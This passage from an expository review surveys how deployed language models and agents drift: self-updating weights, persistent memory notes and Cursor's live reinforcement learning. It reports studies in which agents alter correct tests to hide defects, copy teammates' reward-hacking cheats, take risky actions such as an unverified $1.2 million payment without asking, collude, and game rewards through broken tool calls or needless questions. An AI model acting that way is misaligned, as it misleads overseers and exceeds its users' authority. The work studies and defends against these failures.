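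Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Features*, do this during training on a sequence of tasks. They use a frozen autoencoder as a fixed set of coordinates and define the drift of feature i as

$$d_i = \mathbb{E}\,\left|f_i(x;\theta) - f_i^{\text{ref}}(x)\right|$$

where f_i^ref is the feature's value in a reference model. One version of their method takes the base model as the reference and penalises drift in features that the current task doesn't use. For each task it stores a 197-kilobyte list of features, whereas EWC needs 6.5 gigabytes. Features also make better targets for protection than weights do. When EWC protected the weights that mattered for one task, it constrained the features of other tasks 91% to 96% as much as those of the intended one. For protection at the level of features, the figure was 43% to 61%.

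Nanda and colleagues could call a change progress because they knew the finished circuit. Distance from a fixed reference, such as the January version of CodeBot, doesn't show whether a change is progress, because it grows both when CodeBot learns a new library and when it starts to forget its refusals. Two versions equally far from January's can also be very different from each other. Controls help with the first problem. Tsatsos measured 38 directions unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and found that DeepSeek's training had rotated them about as much as the harmfulness direction. A 30° rotation was therefore not evidence that the training had affected safety in particular.

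January's dictionary also has no entries for anything CodeBot has learned since. A growing reconstruction error would show that something is missing, but not what. Engineers could fit a new dictionary every few months, but if they compare each reference only with the one before, they can miss slow drift, just as they can when a penalty ties a model only to last month's version. Keeping the January reference as well would reveal the total drift for as long as the old tools still work.

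The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hopes for a "differential interpretability" that would check whether a safety-relevant feature is still present after the last million updates. If 50 features implemented refusal, a developer could check them after every batch of updates and perhaps detect a problem before the model's answers changed. But in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's results, the methods that best preserved the refusal direction did not have the lowest rates of harmful compliance, so a model that keeps the direction may still comply with harmful requests.

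## Prototypes that change their weights in use

In most of the experiments so far, researchers decided when to train a model and on what. Several research prototypes instead update some of their weights during normal operation, for example when they read a document or finish a day's work.

### SEAL writes its own training data

Fine-tuning a model on a single passage teaches it surprisingly little. Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 32.7% of questions about passages it couldn't see, and 33.5% after training on them. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, introduced SEAL, which trains a model to turn a passage into better training text, called a self-edit. It works as follows:

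1. The model reads a passage and writes a self-edit, usually a list of statements that follow from the passage.
2. Ordinary fine-tuning on the passage and the self-edit produces a LoRA update.
3. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it, and its accuracy is the self-edit's score.
4. After scoring five self-edits for each of 50 passages, the researchers keep the best one per passage and fine-tune the model to write more like those.

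Step 2 is the inner loop, which changes the model's knowledge. Step 4 is the outer loop, a simple form of reinforcement learning that changes how the model writes self-edits. The researchers ran the outer loop twice. They tested every self-edit three times, so each round needed 750 small training runs and took about six hours on two GPUs.

The table gives accuracy when the model learned one passage at a time and when it learned 200 in a single run:

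| Training text | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and self-edits, before the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and statements written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and self-edits, after the outer loop | 47.0% | 43.8% |

The wording of the prompt mattered about as much as the outer loop. When the researchers asked the original model to rewrite each passage in a few different ways, accuracy was 49.4%, already higher than SEAL's main result. The outer loop then raised it to 55.6%. Across five prompts, two rounds of the outer loop added 2.5 to 11.4 points.

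They also tested SEAL on ARC, a set of puzzles in which a model must infer a rule from a few example grids. Here a self-edit selects ways to generate more examples from the given ones, such as rotating them, and sets the learning rate and the number of passes, but contains no new text. After Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct practised on 11 puzzles, 72.5% of its self-edits for eight others led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before the outer loop and 0% when the model only saw the examples in its prompt. A configuration chosen by people scored 100%, because the researchers had picked puzzles that it could solve. With five self-edits per puzzle, 72.5% is only 29 successes out of 40. The test shows that a model can learn to choose training settings, but such a small set of selected puzzles is weak evidence about reasoning in general.

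Most of these tests discard each update before the next passage or puzzle. To measure forgetting, Zweiger and colleagues kept the updates from eight consecutive passages and retested the model on the earlier passages after each update. Accuracy on those passages declined gradually but did not collapse, even though the method has no replay or other protection against forgetting. Eight updates is a short sequence, however. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) uses 20 facts and adds a useful comparison with the original model when it is given the fact in its prompt.

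*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that SEAL's self-edits only supply data and settings to a fixed update procedure, so the model can't invent a new way to train. But its skill at writing self-edits is stored in the same weights they change. If each updated model writes the next self-edit, it could gradually get worse at teaching itself, and the eight-passage test can't distinguish that from ordinary forgetting. Zweiger and colleagues suggest a variant in which a separate teacher model writes the self-edits, which would avoid this problem if the teacher stayed frozen.

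SEAL's outer loop also needs questions with known answers, but documents in everyday use don't come with them. The model might write its own questions, but then its mistakes about a passage could end up in the test too.

### Learning while reading

In test-time training, a model takes gradient steps on the text it is reading. The main aim is to handle long documents cheaply. In an ordinary transformer, each new token attends to all earlier ones, so the cost per token grows with the length of the document. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, limit attention to the last 8,000 tokens and store older material in the weights. After every batch of b = 1,000 tokens, the model updates itself:

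$$W_i = W_{i-1} - \eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{batch } i}\nabla \ell_t(W_{i-1})$$

Here ℓ_t is the usual next-token loss and η is the learning rate. A document of 128,000 tokens therefore causes 128 updates.

An ordinary pretrained model gains little from updating its weights in use, because it was trained to minimise the loss of fixed weights. Tandon and colleagues therefore add an outer loop. For each training document, they run the updates, measure the loss along the way and adjust the starting weights W₀ to reduce it, which requires differentiating through the updates. A model with 3 billion weights, trained this way on 164 billion tokens, benefited from longer context as much as a full-attention model did, and was 2.7 times faster at 128,000 tokens.

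While the model reads, it updates only one feed-forward layer in each of the last quarter of its blocks. The rest of the network stays frozen, including a second feed-forward layer beside each updated one, which protects what the model learned in pretraining. When the model writes a long answer, it also trains on its own output, updating once every 1,000 tokens. The weights reset to W₀ for each new document, so errors can't carry over to the next user. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) adapts the approach to existing pretrained models by changing only selected matrices in their feed-forward layers.

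Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, instead give the model a separate small network as a memory. For each token x_t, the model computes two vectors, a key and a value, and the memory M learns to produce the value from the key. If g_t is the gradient of the memory's squared error on that token, its weights change by

$$S_t = \eta_t S_{t-1} - \theta_t\,g_t \qquad\quad M_t = (1-\alpha_t)M_{t-1} + S_t$$

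A token that the memory predicts badly produces a large gradient, so it changes the memory more. S carries some of that surprise over to the next tokens, and α erases old content. If α were always 0.01, for example, 37% of the old content would remain after 100 tokens. This forgetting is deliberate. Without it, accuracy on a long-document test fell from 92.7% to 85.6%. The outer training run sets the weights that the model uses to compute η, θ and α for each token, and those weights then stay fixed.

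The best version of Titans found a number hidden in 16,000 tokens of text 97% of the time, compared with 4% for an earlier test-time training design. The paper also reports that Titans can handle more than 2 million tokens. However, the models had at most 760 million weights. *Titans Revisited* (2025) also found the results hard to reproduce because the original paper was released without code and left several design choices unclear.

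*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) introduced a successor, Hope, that freezes much less. Hope has a chain of feed-forward blocks that update at different intervals, so a slow block may still hold something that a fast one has overwritten. It also has a memory that changes how it computes keys, values and even learning rates as it reads. The weights that form the memory's lookup queries never adapt, and every other part starts from a state set by the outer run.

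To test the multi-speed blocks on their own, the researchers added them to Llama 3 models and had the models learn to translate Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other, from material in their context. An ordinary model scored much lower than when it learned each language separately, while the version with three extra levels almost matched those separate scores. Small Hope models fine-tuned for a long-document test did well up to 10 million tokens. Hope is still weak at exact recall. At 16,000 tokens, it found a hidden identification code 25% of the time, compared with 41% for a standard transformer.

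### Keeping what was learned

*Nested Learning* argues that a model of this kind has no clear boundary between training and use. It also classifies test-time training as in-context learning, because the knowledge disappears with the context. By that standard, a CodeBot that trained itself on a customer's files and then reset would have stored context temporarily in its weights, not made a deployment-time update.

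Newer prototypes try to make the changes last. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) proposes a daily cycle in which the assistant keeps the day's corrections and preferences in its context, trains on them overnight and starts the next morning with an empty context. In the paper's test, this preserved 80.4% of the knowledge. Repeatedly summarising the context, as coding assistants do, preserved 36.8% after three cycles. Three cycles are too few to show how a year of nightly training would affect the weights.

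*Cortex* (2026), the most recent of these systems, also turns material from the context into lasting weight changes. It distinguishes between central training, which builds a shared model from broad data, and local learning, which adapts the model to a particular user, profession or workplace.

### Writing to a few memory slots

Persistent updates bring back the problem of forgetting. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, try to limit it by changing very few weights at a time. They replace one feed-forward layer of a 1.3-billion-weight model with a memory of a million slots, each with a key and a value. Each token looks up only the few slots whose keys match it best. Updating all the slots that a new fact uses would still cause forgetting, since some of them also help with grammar or general knowledge. So the method scores each slot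 i by

$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)}\cdot\log\frac{|B|+1}{n_i+1}$$

where c(i) is how often the current batch uses the slot, |B| is 1,000 batches of ordinary pretraining text and n_i is how many of those use it. Search engines use the same formula, TF-IDF, to find words that are distinctive of a document. A slot that all 1,000 batches use scores exactly zero, however often the new fact uses it. One that none of them use has its share of the lookups multiplied by 6.9. Training then changes only the values in the 500 highest-scoring slots, or 0.05% of the memory. The keys and the rest of the network stay frozen.

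The model learned 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, with a single batch of paraphrases for each. Its score on NaturalQuestions, a set of unrelated factual questions, fell by 11%, compared with 71% for LoRA and 89% for full fine-tuning, even though it learned the new facts just as well. Results were similar on a stream of 1,824 chunks of Wikipedia articles.

The comparison uses SGD for the sparse method and AdamW for the other two, but this doesn't explain the sparse method's advantage. The sparse method also forgot less when all three used AdamW. With SGD, full fine-tuning and LoRA either learned little or forgot a lot. The full fine-tuning run that learned the most scored 0.65 on the new facts but only 0.01 on NaturalQuestions, where runs that barely changed the model scored 0.14.

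A longer stream might be harder. The scoring protects slots that ordinary text uses, but the background counts never change, so nothing marks the slots that hold recently learned facts. A thousand facts with 500 slots each could fit into a million slots without sharing, but the Wikipedia stream changed 10,000 slots per chunk, so each slot changed about 18 times on average. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that for isolated facts, looking up a document is the natural solution today. They hope the method will extend to skills such as coding, which are harder to look up. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such memories to pretrained models and again finds little forgetting, while full fine-tuning badly damaged mathematical reasoning.

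### A fixed rule and changing weights

All these systems have the same general form:

$$W_t = U_\varphi(W_{t-1}, x_t)$$

The update rule U uses the new text x_t to change the weights from W_{t−1} to W_t, and φ is everything in U that an earlier training run or an engineer has fixed. Ordinary training science applies well to φ. In Titans, for instance, φ comes from a training run with a fixed dataset, a last step and a final checkpoint, and researchers can plot loss against model size. Those measurements don't directly describe the weights U will produce from a particular user's text.

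| System | What changes | What stays frozen | Longest stream | Do updates last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL | A low-rank update to the weights | The fine-tuning procedure | 8 passages | Only in the forgetting test |
| Test-time training (Tandon and colleagues) | One feed-forward layer in each of the last blocks | Everything else | 128,000 tokens | No, they end with the document |
| Titans | The memory network | Everything else | Over 2 million tokens | No, they end with the context |
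| Hope | Its memories and feed-forward blocks | Queries and starting states | 10 million tokens | Slow blocks could keep them, but no test spans several users |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | Values in selected slots | Everything else | 1,824 chunks of text | Yes, for everyone who uses the model |

Resetting the weights makes evaluation much easier. If every document starts from W₀, an evaluator can draw 10,000 documents, let the model update itself on each one and average the losses. Hoeffding's inequality then applies just as it does to a frozen model, provided that users' documents resemble the test documents and aren't longer. If updates persist, the thousandth one starts from weights that the previous 999 produced. To evaluate the model at that point, an evaluator has to run many complete histories, each a thousand updates long. The outer loop doesn't ensure good performance there either,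 since Tandon and colleagues trained their rule to work well over at most 128 updates.

Freezing most of the network doesn't remove the difficulty. *Cortex* points out that frozen weights still take part in a computation that later updates can change, which also follows from Peng and colleagues' equation for safety drift. No one has tested whether refusals survive the updates made by SEAL or sparse memory fine-tuning.

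*In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of learning in deployment is the loss of certification, not the computing time. A released model accumulates benchmark reports, safety reviews and integration tests that refer to one particular set of stored numbers. The paper's method lets a model learn a sequence of updates without changing the developer's released 4-bit file, and it includes a proof that training cannot alter the file. This keeps the certified version available, but the old reports and reviews still don't cover the updated model.

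## Agents that keep memories while weights stay fixed

An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a terminal and reading each result before it takes the next step. Many agents also keep files between sessions. Such an agent can behave differently in June than in January even if no weight has changed, because it now reads different text. The change comes about in a loop:

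1. The agent works on a task.
2. It gets feedback, such as a passing test or a complaint from the user.
3. It stores a lesson, an example or the whole transcript.
4. On a later task, software adds some of the stored text to the model's context, and the model acts differently.

In symbols, the agent's action a and its memory m follow

$$a_t \sim \pi\big(\cdot \mid x_t,\, r(m_t, x_t)\big) \qquad\quad m_{t+1} = \Phi(m_t, x_t, a_t, f_t)$$

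where x is the task, r picks out the stored text to show the model, f is the feedback and Φ is the rule for writing to memory. The frozen network π never changes.

A common example is a coding agent's project instruction file, often called CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which the agent reads at the start of every session. Suppose CodeBot repairs an outdated test in March and adds the line "when a test fails, update the test" to this file. In May, a test fails because the login check is broken, and CodeBot follows that line and updates the test instead of fixing the login check.

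### Memory, workflow and tools

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measured how such loops affect safety. In one experiment, a coding agent built on the open model Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on real software bugs for three rounds and condensed its attempts into general strategies. The researchers then asked it for malicious code, with those strategies in its context. In another, an automatic search revised an agent's workflow (the sequence of model calls that produces an answer) over 20 rounds to raise its score on programming problems. In a third, the researchers gave seven leading models hand-written records of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance.

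| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After, with a cautionary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of bug fixes | Refusals of harmful requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory of bug fixes | Successful harmful requests | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Memory of past cases | Unsafe actions | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Workflow | Refusals of harmful requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Successful harmful requests | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

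After the three rounds, a quarter of the bug-fixing agent's answers were neither refusals nor successes, so not every request it stopped refusing produced working malware. The improved workflow, which looked harmless, generated three answers and combined them. The combining step favoured detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a malicious request can be the most harmful one.

In the hand-written cases, the models copied whatever had earned good ratings before. One medical agent reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. These cases show that a misleading memory can steer a model, but not how often an agent would form such a memory by itself. A simulated customer-service agent formed one during a run of 100 rounds. Its behaviour on ten test questions was stable until round 60, when it suddenly got much worse. Shortly before, it had received a high rating after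 granting an unreasonable refund and concluded that refunds earn high ratings.

The tool experiments are weaker evidence of drift. Agents wrote a tool for one task and reused it in a riskier one, and on average 65.5% of these second tasks ended unsafely. When agents imported code projects containing hidden malicious code, even the best model refused only 7.3% of them. Neither experiment shows a model getting worse, because a frozen model might make the same mistakes when first deployed, but the loop does keep bad tools in use.

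For memory, a short cautionary prompt telling the agent to treat stored experiences as references and decide for itself recovered about a quarter of the lost refusals. A short prompt to check imported projects for safety worked much better, raising the model's refusal rate from 7.3% to 69%.

### A habit learned from easy problems

Lessons can also mislead when all of them are correct. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) gave models a choice between solving a mathematics problem directly, which deducted 0.2 points, and using a coding tool, which deducted 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The tool is therefore worth using on a hard problem if it raises the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points, but on an easy problem it must raise that chance by about 42.

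The models first went through up to five rounds of easy problems, whose results stayed in their context, and then faced hard ones:

| Model | Tool use on hard problems: start | After five rounds | Accuracy: start | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Trained with DPO to use the tool | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Trained with GRPO to use the tool | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |
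| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |

DPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning. Both had made the model use the tool more, but putting a handful of easy problems in the context undid this. The researchers also report that the trained models ended up less accurate than the untrained one. The difference is small. The percentages are all consistent with a test of 157 problems, where a gap of 5 points is about eight answers.

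### Thousands of interactions

*Remembering More, Risking More* by Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) goes well beyond five rounds and has the longest streams. It simulates one assistant in a medical practice and another in a university registrar's office, each with about 4,000 interactions and no attacker. It also uses real mailboxes from the energy company Enron. In one mailbox of 1,867 emails, violations piled up even for an agent without memory, partly because the emails became more sensitive as the company approached collapse. Counting failures over time would have made memory look responsible for this increase.

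They therefore asked the same 40 questions after every 200 interactions, without letting the agent store anything from the test. They counted a failure against memory only if the answer was unsafe, the same model answered safely without memory, and the unsafe content came from retrieved text. The failure rate in the two simulated offices climbed to between 30% and 50% with memory systems that search widely through old material, but often stayed between 10% and 20% with one that mostly retrieves recent material. The questions had caused trouble in a pilot run, so the rates in ordinary use would be lower, but randomly chosen questions showed the same upward trend.

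Summaries caused some of the failures. One system read that employee A would receive £15,000 in severance pay and employee B £25,000, and stored the two amounts as a range for European staff. When employee C asked, the agent promised £20,000.

### Notes that outgrow their occasion

The newest experiments use much stronger models. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) had agents do routine chores for a user who told them to stop asking for confirmation. After one chore, Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved a note that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". In a later simulated session with this note, it sent a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account in all ten trials. Without the note, it asked first every time.

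In a second experiment, agents spent up to 15 sessions correctly updating outdated tests, much like CodeBot in March. They then met correct tests that had caught a broken safeguard, such as a permission check that gave strangers administrator rights. The table gives the share of trials in which an agent took a risky action without asking, and the share in which it altered a test so that the defect no longer showed:

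| Model | Risky action: no memory | With own note | Hidden defect: no memory | After 1 session | After 10 | After 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5% | 80.1% | 11.0% | 52.0% | 78.0% | 99.3% |
| Sonnet 5 | 8.2% | 38.7% | 3.2% | 54.2% | 82.3% | 79.7% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.5% | 53.5% | 12.0% | 10.5% | 76.8% | 70.2% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 15.7% | 5.0% | 7.2% | 41.2% | 17.8% |
| Fable 5 | 0.8% | 4.9% | 0% | 3.2% | 5.3% | 8.0% |

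More sessions did not always make things worse, but the figure for each number of sessions is based on only six notes, so the drop for Opus 4.8 may be chance. Stronger models do not always resist better either. On a benchmark whose tests contradict the instructions, notes raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74% and Sonnet 4.6's by only 4 points, while Fable 5's barely changed. All the later tasks were deliberately outside the situation where the agent wrote its note, so these rates are not estimates of how often a deployed agent would fail.

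### Reading, deleting and rolling back

Text has large practical advantages over weights. An operator can read CodeBot's notes, search them for the word "confirmation" and delete one line without touching the rest. With weights, the operator can restore an old checkpoint but loses everything the model has learned since.

In *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) simulated ordinary 24-turn chats with OpenClaw, an agent that keeps its memory in text files, and scored the changes to those files by how much the changes loosened rules on permission, tool use and independent action. With GPT-5.4, ordinary chats scored 5.5 on average, about the same as chats containing a planted malicious instruction (5.0 to 6.0). A defence called StateGuard has other models review each change after the chat and undoes those they judge risky. With three models voting, the average score for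 GPT-5.4 over all the chats fell from 5.5 to 0.05, and each check cost less than half a cent.

However, StateGuard also undid 59% of the harmless changes, so the agent lost most of what it had usefully learned. The researchers suggest asking the user to confirm doubtful changes, but many users want an agent that doesn't need their confirmation.

Another option is to leave the memory unchanged and check what the agent retrieves. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that compares the people and details in a request with those in the retrieved text before the model answers. It caught 97% to 98% of the failures, though its published scores imply that roughly half of its warnings were false.

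Reading a note doesn't fully show how it will affect an agent's actions. Liang and colleagues had a model rate how much each of 599 notes permitted, and it rated 93% as permitting more than the user had. But notes rated as narrow still led to risky actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for those rated broadest. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, cites work in which individually harmless experiences become harmful when the agent retrieves them together, which a filter that checks one note at a time would miss.

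Deletion has limits too, because it leaves any summary or script that CodeBot has already based on the bad note. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summarising can make a memory drift from what happened, and measures that drift against a reference record. An operator who kept the original log could rebuild the memory without the bad entry, but would have to store everything users said.

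### Habits that spread

Several agents often share one memory, as when every programmer at a company uses the same instruction file. In another experiment by Han and colleagues, eight agents chose whether to collude and could see everyone's earlier choices and rewards. When collusion needed only four participants, early successes encouraged the rest to join. In one run the number of colluders rose from five to seven to eight, even though the model had been trained against collusion. When collusion needed six or eight participants, early failures drove it down, often to nearly zero, so a shared history can also spread caution.

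*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments in which agents were given programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking the rules. Working alone, 7% of the agents cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% cheated once the record showed a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% when it showed only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the record still showed agents a method that worked, and 34% of those that then saw the cheat there also cheated. In networks of 256 agents that each saw six neighbours' work, cheating rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds.

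These results are for one OpenAI model. Results for other models varied a lot, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it was shown a cheat that had been accepted.

The habit was much weaker when only notes carried over. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent received only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. This seems to contradict the strong effect of notes in *The Memory Trap*, where notes usually did more harm than full transcripts. The results may differ because the agents in *The Memory Trap* were writing down a correct procedure for future use, whereas Vaid's were describing a single problem.

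### Months that a test cannot recreate

Before release, an evaluator could fill CodeBot's memory with thousands of invented notes. A realistic history is much harder to invent because each entry depends on earlier ones. A note changes CodeBot's next suggestion, the programmer reacts to that suggestion, and the reaction leads to another note. The 4,000-interaction streams don't capture this because the incoming messages didn't depend on the agent's answers. Shuffling those messages left the upward trend in place for most memory systems. This suggests that order matters less than content, but only when the agent's actions don't affect what comes next.

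The refund incident shows how much can depend on one event. If such an event had a one-in-60 chance of happening in each round, a 50-round test would miss it 43% of the time. Evaluators can instead copy the memory of an agent already in use and test the copy, which takes few resources because all users share the same network. But by then the agent has already learned the habit, and the memory may contain private data.

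### What stays true of the frozen network

Many findings about the January model still hold in June because its weights and circuits are the same. It has not forgotten anything in its weights or lost plasticity, and no feature has rotated away from a probe. The operator can restore the January system exactly by removing every stored note and tool.

The model's inputs no longer resemble the ones evaluators used, because each request now includes six months of notes. Vaid used a probe for the idea that cheating is allowed to measure the effect of added text inside Llama-3.1-8B, changing only the text and keeping the network the same. A record with an accepted cheat produced a reading of 0.49, on a scale where 0 is an agent working alone and 1 is an agent told that it may cheat.

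Because a frozen model's weights don't change, any behavior that a memory brings out could have appeared before the memory existed if someone had shown the model the same text. Evaluators can search for such texts in advance, but even 20 notes, each either present or absent, allow over a million possible memories.

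## Deployed models retrained every few hours

Agents with memory files change while their weights stay fixed, but Cursor has updated the weights of two models in its code editor. It trained them on what users did with their output and released the new weights within hours. Cursor's accounts are the best public evidence about updating a commercial language model after deployment, although the company is describing its own products.

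### When to suggest nothing

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer can press Tab to accept it. It runs whenever someone types or moves the cursor, more than 400 million times a day. The next edit is often impossible to guess, and then it is best to show nothing, because wrong suggestions are distracting. GitHub's rival assistant, Copilot, used a separate filter to decide when to show nothing. In 2022 Parth Thakkar found that the filter scored each request on 11 features, and Copilot showed no suggestion if the score was below 15%.

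Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how they trained the Tab model itself to hold back. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so a model that maximises the reward shows suggestions above that threshold and nothing below it. To set the threshold at 40%, the engineers would use rewards of 0.6 and −0.4. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

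The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both are relative changes, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before, since 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01. For example, if they used to accept 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now see 79 and still accept about 30, but reject only 49 instead of 70. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from leaving out unwanted suggestions. The comparison is only with the previous model, so it doesn't separate the effect of live training from other changes.

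### Release as a step of training

Tab learns by a policy gradient method, which makes actions that earned a high reward more likely. The gradient of the average reward J is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{s,\;a\sim\pi_\theta}\left[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\right]$$

where s is the state of the programmer's code, a is what the model shows, and R is the reward. The average is over actions that the current model π_θ takes. After a single update, the logs come from a model that is no longer the current one.

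Engineers can reweight an old model's logs, but only while the new model behaves similarly. If the new model would make a suggestion 50% of the time in a situation where the old one made it 1% of the time, each logged example of that suggestion has to count 50 times. A few chance acceptances would then dominate the estimate. The simplest way to get on-policy data is to give users the new model and record what they do. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain reported that releasing a checkpoint and collecting data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours, which allows 12 to 16 rounds a day.

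Frequent release also keeps the rewards up to date with the model's effect on its users, which is the problem that performative prediction describes. However, the rewards can reflect a new version's effect only after people start using it.

RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) calls Tab the first successful case of improving a production service with online reinforcement learning. Recommender systems had been learning from clicks for years, but most language model providers still released a new version every few months.

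### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, is much larger than Tab and does whole tasks by editing files and running commands. Composer 2 has 1.04 trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them for each token, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Cursor started from the open model Kimi K2.5, continued its pretraining on code, and then used reinforcement learning in simulated coding sessions.

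In March 2026, Cursor described adding live use to this training. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that a programmer's computer is much easier to simulate than the programmer. The simulated computer is also imperfect. Federico Cassano, Composer 2's research lead, notes in Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that models can sometimes tell when an environment is simulated and behave differently in it.

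Each cycle of what Cursor calls real-time RL has five steps:

1. Users work with the current checkpoint, and Cursor collects billions of tokens from their sessions.
2. Software turns the users' reactions into rewards. Daily Dose of Data Science gives as examples whether a user kept an edit and whether the next message expressed dissatisfaction.
3. The training system computes an update to all the model's weights, not just an adapter.
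4. The new version takes a set of regression tests, which check that it has not become worse. They include CursorBench, a collection of tasks from real coding sessions by Cursor's own engineers.
5. If there is no significant regression, Cursor releases the new version to users of Auto, the setting in which Cursor picks the model.

The whole process takes about five hours. If every cycle led to a release, there would be about 1,750 releases a year. At that pace, Composer would be updated five times in 25 hours, as many times as in the longest safety experiment described earlier. It would match TiC-LM's 113 monthly updates in about 24 days.

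To measure the benefit, Cursor ran A/B tests, which give different versions to different users at the same time. With Composer 1.5, edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the codebase, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and users waited 10.3% less for answers. These gains are modest. If 80% of edits had stayed before, a relative rise of 2.28% would bring that to 81.8%. Jackson and colleagues don't report starting rates, margins of error or test length. The first two measures are also close to what the training appears to reward, so they are weaker evidence that the code got better.

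### Why live data come last

Learning from live use is inefficient. In a simulation, the model can try the same task 16 or 128 times, and the training algorithm can compare the attempts. A real user gives it one attempt, so a failure might mean the answer was bad or just that the task was hard. The rewards are therefore noisy, and each update needs a very large batch. Cassano adds that many of Cursor's processors sit idle waiting for on-policy data.

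The model also has to be good before live training begins, since people won't use a bad one, and without users there is no feedback. This is why Cursor first teaches its model reasoning and tool use in simulation. In the Sequoia Capital episode, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied much of the infrastructure, calls live training the "cherry on top".

Cassano expects the five-hour cycle to lengthen again because feedback will arrive less often. Users currently respond to most edits within an hour, but an agent that works alone for half a day gets feedback only when it finishes. Jackson and colleagues expect this rarer feedback to be more informative, because users will be judging a complete result.

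### Two ways to avoid a bad reward

Composer learned at least two exploits during live training. The first involved tool calls, the commands it uses to read files or run programs. The software originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a negative reward.

The model could learn to make broken calls without being directly rewarded for them, because the probabilities of all possible actions add up to one. Each time training made a failed attempt less likely, it made the alternatives more likely, including the broken call. Suppose a success earns 1 and a failure −1. A real attempt with a 30% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.4, which is worse than the zero from a broken call that is discarded. The engineers corrected this by counting broken tool calls as negative examples, but they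 don't explain how they noticed the problem.

The second exploit was harder to distinguish from good behaviour. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and the reward never penalised it for code it hadn't written, so it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged further questions, so the share of answers with edits fell sharply. The engineers noticed this in their monitoring and changed the reward until the share stabilised, but they haven't published the new formula.

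Both exploits rely on the option to earn zero reward, which is also what makes Tab work. Tab earns zero when it shows nothing, which is often the right choice. Composer learned ways to earn zero on tasks that users wanted it to attempt.

### What users notice

Jackson and colleagues think reward exploits are a bigger risk in live training than in simulation, but harder to sustain. In simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want to get something done, so they object when the model cheats, and each exploit in effect becomes a bug report. The researchers argue that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model.

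The argument works best for failures that users notice quickly, such as both of Composer's exploits. Someone who asks for an edit and gets a question, or a command that doesn't run, can see that the work isn't done. Even so, users' annoyance alone did not stop either exploit. Training kept rewarding broken calls and unnecessary questions until an engineer changed the reward.

Users may also reward behaviour that is bad for them. For example, users' ratings contributed to the flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025. A coding agent could learn to sound confident that its tests cover everything.

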